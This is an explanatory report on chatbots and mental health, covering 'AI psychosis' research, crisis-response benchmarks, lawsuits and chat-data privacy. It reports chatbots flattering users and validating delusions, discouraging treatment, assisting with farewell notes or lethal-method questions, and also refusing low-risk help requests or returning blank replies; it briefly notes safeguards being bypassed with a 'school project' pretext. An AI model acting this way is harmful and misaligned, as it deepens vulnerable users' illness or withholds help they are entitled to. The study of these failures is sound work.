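Reports of people becoming delusional during intense chatbot use have led to the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the research, describes it as a label for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen around the time someone is using a chatbot, and concludes that the evidence so far can't establish that the chatbot is the cause.

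*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the user's existing vulnerabilities combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts. For example, someone might mention feeling that songs on the radio are about them. The chatbot treats this as true and suggests what the songs could mean. The person returns the next day more convinced and with more songs to discuss, and the chatbot's replies now build on the earlier exchange because it is part of the text the chatbot continues.

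Two British case reports from June 2026 show why it is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a psychosis. In one, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He then slept for about five hours in six nights while talking to ChatGPT about his spiritual awakening. The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but it also told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic, partly because of what the chatbot had said. Doctors detained him and restricted his use of chatbots, and he recovered over several weeks. But he had also stopped taking drugs and started sleeping again, and Shah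 and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the other patient, a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she had also had a fever, confusion and a week without sleep, any of which could point to a physical illness.

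*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined messages from people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Chatbots repeatedly encouraged users' sense of their own greatness, the language became affectionate or intimate, and users misunderstood whether the AI was sentient. Conversations with these relationship themes became extremely long. Because the researchers sought out people who reported harm, the logs can't show how common such spirals are.

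Medical records can give a rough idea of how often patients get worse with chatbot use. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a medical centre in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients, and Futurism reports that they found 181 notes mentioning chatbots and dozens of patients who appeared to have got worse. Aarhus University's *New research* says the harm was mainly worsened delusions. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, adds that chatbots had encouraged self-harm and aggravated eating disorders in some patients.

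Both searches probably missed cases, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it and the clinician writes it down. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Bergson and colleagues say their figure converges with this estimate, but OpenAI's also includes people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

The dispute about cause comes down to three possibilities, and more than one could be true, even of the same person.

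**Chatbots worsen psychosis that has already begun.** This claim has the most support. Bergson and colleagues classified their 28 cases by the chatbot's role. In 18, it had amplified existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, and in six others it had become the subject of the delusion.

These 28 cases are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. The researchers put only three in that category, using a classification that nobody has validated clinically. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, but 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, so few of them had been entirely well. Psychosis also tends to start with months of subtle changes, and if someone begins using a chatbot during those months, the chatbot can seem to have started it.

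**Young adults at higher risk of psychosis tend to use chatbots more often.** *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25. Those whose answers suggested a raised risk of psychosis were no more likely than others to have tried AI chatbots. But among those who had, 22% of the higher-risk group used them several times a day, compared with 10% of the rest. Higher-risk users were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend or therapist. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

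The timing of the Tennessee cases is also inconclusive. Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. The time after the release made up only a little over half of the study period, but far more people were using chatbots by then, so cases would probably have risen with any model.

To learn whether chatbots contribute to delusions, researchers would need to follow a large group of young people from before any of them fell ill, with access to their chat logs. They can't ethically assign someone to a chatbot that feeds delusions, but they can test the chatbots. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 by giving it more of the earlier conversation before its reply. For every 100 extra messages, the rate of chatbot behaviour linked to delusions rose by about four percentage points, even after allowing for how the chatbot had behaved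 earlier. This makes it more plausible that chatbots worsen delusions, because the people most at risk tend to have the longest conversations.

A chatbot can do serious harm by worsening an illness that is already developing. The British patient's chatbot may not have started his mania, but it gave him reasons to turn down treatment.

### Gentle friction

A chatbot can avoid sycophancy without arguing with the user. Validation is part of good therapy, and people who don't feel understood rarely listen to what comes next. A therapist can validate a feeling by saying "it makes sense that you felt humiliated." But a therapist who says "she was trying to humiliate you" is accepting a claim about someone who isn't in the room, and can't know whether it is true.

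A model that contradicts users too readily can also do harm. Someone who finally describes a partner's threats doesn't need to hear the partner's side. In Cheng's live experiment, the researchers heard only one account of each quarrel, and some participants may have been right. Being more willing to apologise was not necessarily an improvement for them. Disagreement can also be as automatic as agreement. In Parikh's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered yes 59% of the time to questions such as "Should I go with Luna?" but only 8% of the time to "I should go with Luna, right?", though the choice was the same.

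Flatly contradicting a delusion is also a poor response, because the person may stop talking. Clinicians more often ask how the person came to the belief and address the fear and lost sleep that go with it, without pretending to share the belief.

Mitch Prinstein, who led the panel behind the APA's guide, told Scientific American that therapy "naturally involves gentle friction". The friction makes a person reconsider, and they stay willing to do so because it is gentle. Suppose a man writes that nobody at work answered his message, so everyone there must despise him. A sycophantic chatbot would tell him that his colleagues sound cruel, and a contrary one would tell him that he is being irrational. A good therapist might say that silence from a whole team would hurt, then ask when he sent the message and whether anyone had been friendly to him that week.

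Phoenix Ehmann, of Massachusetts, has had both helpful and harmful validation from a chatbot. Ehmann told WHDH that they asked it for pep talks after losing a job, and that it was good at emotional support. Later they asked it about an improv venue that they felt had not respected one of their boundaries, and it agreed that the venue's behaviour was "just awful". Ehmann went for a walk to cool off but was still so visibly angry that someone called the police.

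## Why does the guide rule out chatbots in a crisis?

Evidence supports the APA's advice not to rely on a chatbot in a crisis. Chatbots can recommend help but usually can't bring it, and they still miss some people who are in danger. Current models rarely encourage suicide outright, and the best handle a plainly stated crisis well. But they do worse when a user only hints at the danger, and many replies leave out some of the help that clinicians think the person needs.

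### When the rule applies, and whom to contact

The guide rules out chatbots for people with thoughts of harming themselves or someone else, urges to self-harm, or signs of psychosis. TecnoAndroid reports that people in these situations should contact their own doctor or their country's emergency number, and Assodigitale adds that talking to a chatbot must not delay human help.

Those two contacts leave a gap at night, when the doctor's office is closed and someone who is frightened by suicidal thoughts but has not acted on them may feel that an ambulance is too much. In the United States, anyone can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, at any hour and reach a trained counsellor. Texting may suit people who turned to a chatbot because they could not bear to say the words aloud. Mortali and Da Silva, of the New York City branch of the National Alliance on Mental Illness, recommend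 the lifeline for suicidal thoughts, severe distress and psychosis. They also suggest the nearest emergency department, a therapist, or a trusted friend or relative. The 988 number does not work in most other countries, so a chatbot that doesn't know where the user is may give a number that doesn't work there.

### The steps of a crisis response

The American Psychological Association wrote in 2025 that chatbots' ability to manage a crisis was "limited and unpredictable". How limited depends on the step.

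| Step | What it involves | What a chatbot can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the risk | Picking up both open statements and hints | Usually notices open statements; often misses hints |
| Assess it | Asking about intentions, plans, and what keeps the person safe | The best models ask most of the questions; weaker ones leave many out |
| Respond safely | Calming the person and giving no help with harm | Rarely encourages harm, but is less good at calming people |
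| Connect the person to help | Getting them to someone who can act | Can give a number, but usually can't make the call |
| Follow up | Checking that help came and that the person is safe | Usually can't, unless the user comes back |

Suppose a student writes at midnight that he has decided to end his life. A crisis counsellor would ask whether he is alone and whether he has already done anything to hurt himself, stay in touch while he finds a flatmate, and try to send emergency services if he were in immediate danger. A good chatbot could ask the same questions. But *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels et al., 2026) points out that general-purpose chatbots usually cannot verify who or where the user is, contact a suitable service, or confirm that the person received support. Because more accurate replies would not close those gaps, a company would have to connect its product to people who can act.

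### Noticing and assessing danger

In 2025, RAND researchers tested how chatbots answered single questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, had 13 clinicians rate the risk of answering each directly, and put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The chatbots matched the clinicians' judgement on questions of very low and very high risk, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*. On questions in between, answers varied widely, including between chatbots. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about how lethal different methods are. Refusing is not always safe either, because ChatGPT frequently refused low-risk requests, such as where someone with suicidal thoughts could find help online.

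Chatbots can miss signs of suicide risk when a user doesn't mention suicide. In the Stanford test of chatbots as therapists, one message said the user had just lost a job, then asked for some local information. A therapist would see the two together as a possible sign of suicide risk. According to Mills Rodrigo, GPT-4o said it was sorry about the job and supplied the information.

More recent models still have this weakness. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that it scored each model on 14 behaviours. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Провал систем защиты ИИ*, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns of real user requests to make the simulations realistic. The test covered 77 model versions. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer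 than before* reported that today's chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide. But most models too readily helped with a farewell note or a story about the user's own death, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some replies gave a helpline number but still completed the harmful task.

A request for a sad story is hard to judge because most people who make one want only a story. A novelist and a person in despair might type the same sentence. The rest of the conversation distinguishes them, so the model has to take an earlier remark about feeling worthless into account when it answers a later request that looks like a writing task. If the purpose is still unclear, the model can reply with a question, which would take the novelist a few seconds to answer.

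K-Bench tested whether models ask about risk. Vowels and colleagues had GPT-4o play 200 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. Suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or drug use could emerge gradually and together, but 40 of the cases involved no risk. They tested 33 models in 125 set-ups with different instructions and amounts of reasoning. A second copy of GPT-4o graded the conversations, and its grades matched the clinicians' consensus on 94% of items.

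The best models handled risk very well. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 96 out of 100, and the lowest-scoring set-up got 52. Models lost marks for failing to explore the risk, where scores averaged 80 and ranged from 22 to 93, but rarely for clinical judgement, where the average was 99.8. A weak model might respond kindly to someone who mentions feeling hopeless but not ask whether they have thought about suicide. Telling models to act like a therapist helped some weak ones, but neither that nor giving models more time to reason made a clear difference on average.

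Professionals can also struggle to judge how urgent a crisis is. When pairs of clinicians in the K-Bench study rated the level of suicide risk in the same conversation, they agreed 66% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, such as high and imminent. Vowels and colleagues also note that no available method predicts precisely who will attempt suicide. A chatbot therefore can't reasonably be expected to predict an attempt, only to notice what the person has said and ask about it.

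A high K-Bench score is weaker evidence that a model handles the later steps well. Some conversations reached their 20-turn limit before the model got to safety planning or a referral, and the researchers did not penalise models for steps they never reached.

### Connecting people to help

A test by Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, looked more closely at this step. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, the clinicians also settled what a good reply should do and gave each item a weight. A model's score is the share of that weight it earned:

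score = weight of the items the reply satisfied ÷ total weight of all items

The median score among the 25 models was 71.4%, and the highest was 88.4%. The models were good at avoiding harm but much worse at steering the conversation toward safety. The table shows the median and highest scores for each part of the response.

| Part of the response | Median model | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Not moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
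| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving resources the person can use | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calming the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Stating the chatbot's limits | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters less than it seems to, because the software that drafted the scoring lists included an item about disclaimers for every conversation. The leading model also wrote the longest replies, and longer replies have more chances to satisfy an item. Adjusting for length moved that model from first place to seventh.

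News coverage made the result sound worse than it was. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, a summary of an article in TIME, put the failure rate at 35% of tests. Rein and colleagues actually found that when a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that the clinicians wanted 35.3% of the time. They then read 200 of those incomplete conversations. Only 5.5% offered no route to human help at any point, and 18% offered none in the final reply. Applied to the 35.3%, those shares give:

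- no route to human help at any point: 35.3% × 5.5% = 1.9% of recognised crises
- no route in the final reply: 35.3% × 18% = 6.4%

Most of the other replies were incomplete or generic. A reply might tell a frightened teenager to "talk to someone" when the clinician wanted it to name a crisis line and suggest which adult to wake. That is a failing, but it is better than no suggestion at all. The worst results came from models that never recognised the crisis, and the 35.3% figure excludes those failures. Llama 4 Maverick satisfied only 20% of the items on recognition.

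The models' replies also did not improve much as the danger became more urgent. Their average score was 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on the plan, a point at which a person would become much more direct.

Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes similar gaps in one chatbot. The chatbot nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged users to reach out to someone, but it gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, in only 41% of replies. In its first reply, it named the risk about 85% of the time when users mentioned past self-harm without suicidal intent, but only about 27% of the time when they mentioned past suicidal thoughts. It acknowledged the risk more often as users disclosed more, but it also tended to close the conversation, which someone who has just admitted to wanting to die could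 easily take as rejection.

Longer conversations also scored lower in DistressBench, at 68.5% against 74.2% for single messages, although nearly all of them had just three user messages. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the models got worse as the conversation went on or the longer cases were simply harder. In about a fifth of the incomplete longer conversations they read, an earlier reply had offered a route to help and the final one left it out. They also had testers try to make one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, fail over conversations of about 40 exchanges. Of the 20 conversations, 18 contained at least one serious failure, most often flattery or agreement that deepened the problem. Because the testers were trying to cause failures, that rate should not be expected in ordinary use.

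Companies could probably fix some of these failures. For 22 of the models, Rein and colleagues took items that a model had failed and showed it two replies, its own and one that satisfied the item. In cases that made up 85% of the lost scoring weight, the model could identify the satisfactory reply when told the item, but did not choose it as the better message when not told. The models therefore seem able to recognise what the clinicians wanted, and better training might get them to produce it. Some disagreement may be legitimate, since clinicians do not always agree on how soon to mention a helpline.

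Both studies tested models directly, whereas a finished product may add a helpline banner or other protection. These protections may not be reliable. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a roundup of published tests on an app company's website, reports that one consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and that none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. The tests also focus on suicide and self-harm, so we can learn little from them about how a chatbot would respond to someone thinking of hurting another person.

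### How many users are at risk?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so those shares were roughly 1.2 million people (Bentley et al., 2026) and about 560,000 people. By June 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to Mills Rodrigo. If the shares had not changed, at least 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent, and at least 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

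A service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them even if it harms nobody, so these figures do not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. The 0.15% leaves out people who only hint at their intentions. Because OpenAI had to use software to find the conversations, even a small error rate could badly distort the estimate. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not at risk, those mistakes would amount to two-thirds of the 0.15%.

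### Could a chatbot call for help automatically?

A company could try to detect when a user is in crisis and alert someone, but even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms because people in crisis are a very small share of users.

Take a million users and assume that 0.15% of them are at risk, that the detector catches 90% of those, and that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- users at risk: 1,000,000 × 0.15% = 1,500
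- correctly flagged: 1,500 × 90% = 1,350
- missed: 150
- wrongly flagged: 998,500 × 1% = 9,985

Only 12% of the 11,335 people flagged are at risk. The accuracy figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on those exact numbers. Even if the false alarm rate were 0.1%, a tenth of the rate assumed here, 43% of the alerts would be wrong.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alert does. If it only makes the chatbot ask "are you thinking about suicide?" and show a helpline number, reaching 1,350 people whose lives the message could save justifies showing it to 9,985 who don't need it. If every alert sent the police to someone's door, there would be more than seven unnecessary visits for each justified one, and a police visit can be frightening or dangerous for a person in psychosis.

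Having staff check each alert would help, but with 900 million users, the same detector would produce about 10.2 million alerts a week. If each took five minutes to read, the company would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. It could reduce the work by sending reviewers only the most serious alerts, but it would then miss more people in crisis.

Alerting parents may be the quickest way to get an adult to a teenager in crisis. But the APA acknowledged in 2025 that some young people use chatbots as their only private outlet, including when home is unsafe. An alert could make things worse for a teenager whose parent is causing the distress. Teenagers who know about the alerts may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Vowels and colleagues list false alarms, consent, confidentiality and professional responsibility among the issues companies would have to settle before giving chatbots more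 power to intervene.

### Lawsuits over deaths

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. According to Mello-Klein's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him advice about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI called the death tragic but denied responsibility. In a court filing that November, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

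Both sides' accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can give a helpline number many times and still make matters worse with what it says in between. Even if OpenAI's count is right, referrals are of limited use when nobody follows them up. A counsellor who had made the same suggestion ten times without success would be expected to try something else.

An earlier case concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who became intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot before his death by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, alleging that the product drew him into a harmful relationship and failed to respond safely to clear warning signs. Character.AI argued that the Constitution's free speech protections covered the chatbot's words, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties agreed to settle in January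 2026, without a ruling on whether the chatbot caused the death.

Families have brought further suits against OpenAI and Google. Both companies deny the claims, according to Digital Trends, and UA.News reported in October 2026 that the cases were continuing. Court cases can uncover conversations and company records that researchers never see. But these suits are brought after a death, so they can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide or help prevent it.

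### What companies have changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. If its software detects that a teenager may be in acute distress, a small team of people reviews the case and can then notify the parents. Mello-Klein reports that ChatGPT has also become better at detecting distress, calming conversations and guiding users to help. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that scan ongoing conversations for signs of a crisis. According to Northeastern University, it also has measures to connect users with crisis support. RBC-Ukraine reports that Google told Axios that Gemini gives people high-quality information and contacts for support services. Some US states now require chatbots to have a crisis protocol.

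Transluce's results suggest that these efforts have reduced the most blatant failures, though the test can't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. The improvement may also be narrow. Northeastern University reports that the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek failed 81% of the time in its researchers' test of sensitive mental health questions. That test covered more than suicide, so a chatbot could have become better at responding to suicidal users and still do badly on it.

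Safeguards can also fail by stopping the chatbot from replying. Rein and colleagues found that one model, as served by its provider, returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would score every blank reply as fully safe.

Ryan McBain, who led the RAND study, doubts that many real users trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, as testers had done by, for example, pretending the information was for a school project. McBain told TribLive that he was more concerned with setting standards for what chatbots tell people who show signs of suicidal thinking. He does not insist that a chatbot perform perfectly every time before its release.

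### People who will tell only a chatbot

The strongest objection to the APA's rule is that some people will tell only a chatbot that they are suicidal. Tom Insel made a similar point in *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question*, a news report that gives suicidal thoughts as an example of something patients may keep from a therapist. The APA's 2025 advisory cites a survey in which 33% of teenagers said they would rather discuss something serious or important with an AI companion than with a person, so these teenagers may not follow advice to talk to a human.

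The objection doesn't show that the rule is wrong. Users should go to a human first because a human can do more, and companies should prepare for the users who won't. If a girl has told only ChatGPT that she wants to die, its reply may be the only chance to get her to a person who can help. A bare refusal would waste that chance and could teach her that telling someone doesn't help.

A good reply would thank her for saying it, ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, and ask whether she is safe right now. It would give her a number she can call or text. If she says she couldn't face a stranger, the chatbot could help her write a two-line message to an aunt or a teacher, then ask whether she has sent it. Current models can do all of this, and it keeps directing her toward another person.

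Making chatbots better at responding to crises carries a risk. Someone who feels calmer after an hour of kind replies may decide not to call anyone, and the danger can return the next night. People may also hear that chatbots are good in a crisis and turn to them first. Even an excellent reply may not be enough for someone developing psychosis, because the person may not believe anything is wrong. These are reasons to judge a chatbot by whether its users reach human help, which neither K-Bench nor DistressBench measured.

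Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a US charity that offers 24-hour support by text message, told TIME that people have contacted the service after learning about it from chatbots. But she said it was still unclear how a chatbot should hand someone over responsibly and how well such referrals work. The user usually has to copy a number, open another app and tell the whole story again to a stranger. A chatbot company could shorten this process with a button that opens a text conversation with a counsellor and, if the user agrees, passes on a summary of what they have already said.

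## What happens to what a person tells a chatbot?

The company that runs a chatbot stores what a person types into it. Depending on the product and the user's settings, the company may also add it to later conversations, let staff read it, train models on it or use it to choose advertisements. Deleting a chat removes most copies within about a month, but some can last for years. Courts can order companies to keep chats and hand them over. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, doesn't apply to most consumer chatbots. A psychologist who heard the same words would have a legal duty to keep them confidential.

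### Storage and memory

If someone types "I have stopped taking my medication" into ChatGPT, OpenAI can usually connect the message to their name. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, dated 10 September 2026, states that the company collects users' messages and files, account details such as their name and date of birth, and their device's internet address and general location. The message stays in the account until the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's help page *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (November 2026). If the user also uploaded a photo of the pill bottle, it may remain after the chat is deleted, because ChatGPT can save uploaded files separately.

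ChatGPT may also save what a person tells it as a "memory" for later conversations. When OpenAI announced this feature in February 2024, it said it had steered ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless users asked, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes a newer version that automatically creates and updates memories from past conversations.

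Memory can improve a chatbot's answers. If a user says they have stopped a medication and asks about dizziness a few weeks later, a record of the change helps the chatbot respond. Axios described a traveller whose stored lab results led ChatGPT to recommend a vaccination that a nurse had not suggested, and the nurse agreed with the recommendation. But Garimella points out in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that a detail from one conversation can silently resurface when the user asks for help with work or money. Stored details can also go out of date. If the user restarts the medication and tells only their doctor, ChatGPT may keep answering as though they were still off it.

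OpenAI invites people to tell ChatGPT when they stop taking a medication. Its Health feature lets US users connect medical records and keep a list of their medications. *Health in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from about 1 December 2026, includes the sample request "I'm no longer taking [medication]. Update my current medications." ChatGPT then changes its own list, but it cannot change the records held by the user's doctor. Someone could feel that they had reported the change while the doctor who prescribed the drug still believes they are taking it.

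### Who can read the message

Most chats probably never have a human reader, but users can't count on that. In early December 2026, OpenAI said that authorised staff and contractors may look at chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last of these. OpenAI asks people not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want anyone to review or use.

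Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated in October, gives a similar warning. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats to judge whether replies were inaccurate or harmful and to suggest better ones. Google separates the chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside contractors, but a message that mentions a small town, an employer and a rare diagnosis could still identify the person who wrote it. Users can keep future chats out of this review by turning off the Keep activity setting, but reviewers may still read them for safety reasons.

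### Training

OpenAI may train its models on chats in personal accounts, including paid Plus and Pro accounts, unless the user opts out. It excludes business, university and health care accounts by default. Even after a user opts out, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one reply may allow OpenAI to train on the entire conversation, according to its August 2026 help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A person who likes a kind answer about their medication might click thumbs up without realising this.

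Anthropic used to train on Claude users' chats only if they had agreed. In 2025 it switched to an opt-out model, as Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October that year to accept the new terms and choose a setting. A user who later opts out stops future training on their chats, but Anthropic can't remove their words from a model it has already trained.

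A model is unlikely to repeat a sentence that appeared only once in its training data, and OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in that data. For most people the stored chat is the greater risk, because anyone who gets into the account can read it.

OpenAI's promises about health conversations have also become weaker. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, from January 2026, OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations in the new health section. Its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 29 June, made this a default instead, and extended it to ordinary chats when the user had connected health data. By December, OpenAI was excluding only the connected records themselves, and the user's general training setting now determines whether it can train on conversations that refer to them. For example, OpenAI would not train on a prescription imported from a hospital,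 but if the setting allows it, it could train on the user's explanation of why they stopped taking the drug.

### Advertising

The APA's warning about marketing applies to some chatbots but not all. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and they appear only on the Free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI says in *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, that it does not show ads near conversations about mental health or to users it identifies as under 18. Advertisers receive totals, such as views and clicks, and never see the chats.

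So no ad should appear below the message about medication. But if ad personalisation and memory are on, ChatGPT may use past chats and memories to choose ads elsewhere. OpenAI does not say on that page whether a remembered health detail could influence an ad below a later conversation about, say, meal planning. Users can turn off ad personalisation, pay for Plus or Pro, or choose a free version that has no ads but allows fewer messages.

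PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026) reported that OpenAI's 30 April policy was the first in which the company stated explicitly that it receives purchase data from advertisers. OpenAI also shares limited user information with marketing partners to promote its own products, but not the content of chats.

In October 2026, Google said that it was not using Gemini chats to show ads and would tell users clearly if that changed. Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude remained free of ads. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI, except those about health, to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram.

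### Deletion

All three companies in the table let users delete chats, but each keeps some data for longer. The retention periods come from OpenAI in November 2026, Google in October 2026 and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as it stood in June 2026.

| Chatbot | Ordinary chats | What can last longer | Temporary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept until the user deletes them, then removed within 30 days | Copies already separated from the account; data kept for security or legal reasons | Kept for up to 30 days |
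| Gemini | Deleted after 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Chats that a human has reviewed, for up to three years | Kept for 72 hours |
| Claude | Removed within 30 days of the user deleting them | Up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training; up to two years if software flags a breach of the rules | Not used for training |

With Gemini, if a reviewer has already read the message about medication, deleting the chat the next day does not delete the reviewer's copy. To prevent this, the user would have had to change the setting or open a temporary chat before typing the message.

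Deleting a ChatGPT chat may not delete a saved memory drawn from it. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat in which the fact first came up, and any other chat or file that mentions it. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up, and the original chat remains.

### The same words in a psychologist's office

A psychologist who heard "I have stopped taking my medication" would probably write it down, so there would still be a record. The difference from a chatbot is what the psychologist may do with the information. Three kinds of protection apply, and people often confuse them.

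**Confidentiality** is the psychologist's duty not to reveal what a patient says. It comes from state law and the profession's code of ethics, and a psychologist who breaks it can lose their licence. The duty has exceptions, such as serious danger to the patient or someone else. A chatbot company's main obligation is to keep its own promises, which it can change.

**Privilege** is narrower and concerns evidence in legal cases. It lets a patient stop a court from forcing a therapist to reveal what the patient said in treatment. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised this privilege in federal cases for patients of licensed psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers. It reasoned that people won't speak frankly in therapy if their words could later be used in court. Patients can lose the privilege, for example by suing someone for psychological harm, which makes their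 own mental health an issue in the case.

**HIPAA**, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, restricts how health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle data for them may use and disclose patients' information. It allows some sharing without the patient's permission, such as sending a diagnosis to an insurer for payment. A few psychologists aren't covered because they don't bill insurers electronically, but they still have a duty of confidentiality.

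HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the information, not on how sensitive it is. Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said this in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026), and added that the United States has no general privacy law to cover what HIPAA doesn't. When a patient copies a medical record from a hospital's website into ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not the one in ChatGPT.

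The same technology can fall under HIPAA when a clinic provides it. A company that handles patient data for a clinic signs a business associate agreement, a contract that binds it to HIPAA's rules. OpenAI offers products for hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance, but it does not offer such an agreement for the Health feature in consumer ChatGPT.

Some states have laws that can protect health data held by companies HIPAA does not cover. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Health Privacy Notice* that what people enter through its health features may count as "consumer health data" under such laws in Washington and Nevada.

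### Courts and chat logs

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions for large organisations and universities. OpenAI called the demand an overreach.

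OpenAI was no longer required to keep new chats after 26 September 2025, but in October it still held some user data from April to September. If a user had deleted the message about medication that June, OpenAI would have removed it by July under its usual policy, but a copy could still have existed in October. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data and that the company was not handing it over at that time.

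The next dispute was over whether OpenAI had to share users' chats with the publishers. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give them a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers wanted to know how ChatGPT used their articles, not anyone's medical history, but the users in the sample had no part in the lawsuit, and many will never know that their chats were included.

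Courts have also considered whether a person's own chats are privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that privilege did not protect documents a fraud defendant created with Claude while preparing his defence. Claude is not a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to the authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably expect them to be confidential. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the same month, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her ChatGPT material. That decision relied on a separate rule that protects a party's preparation for a lawsuit.

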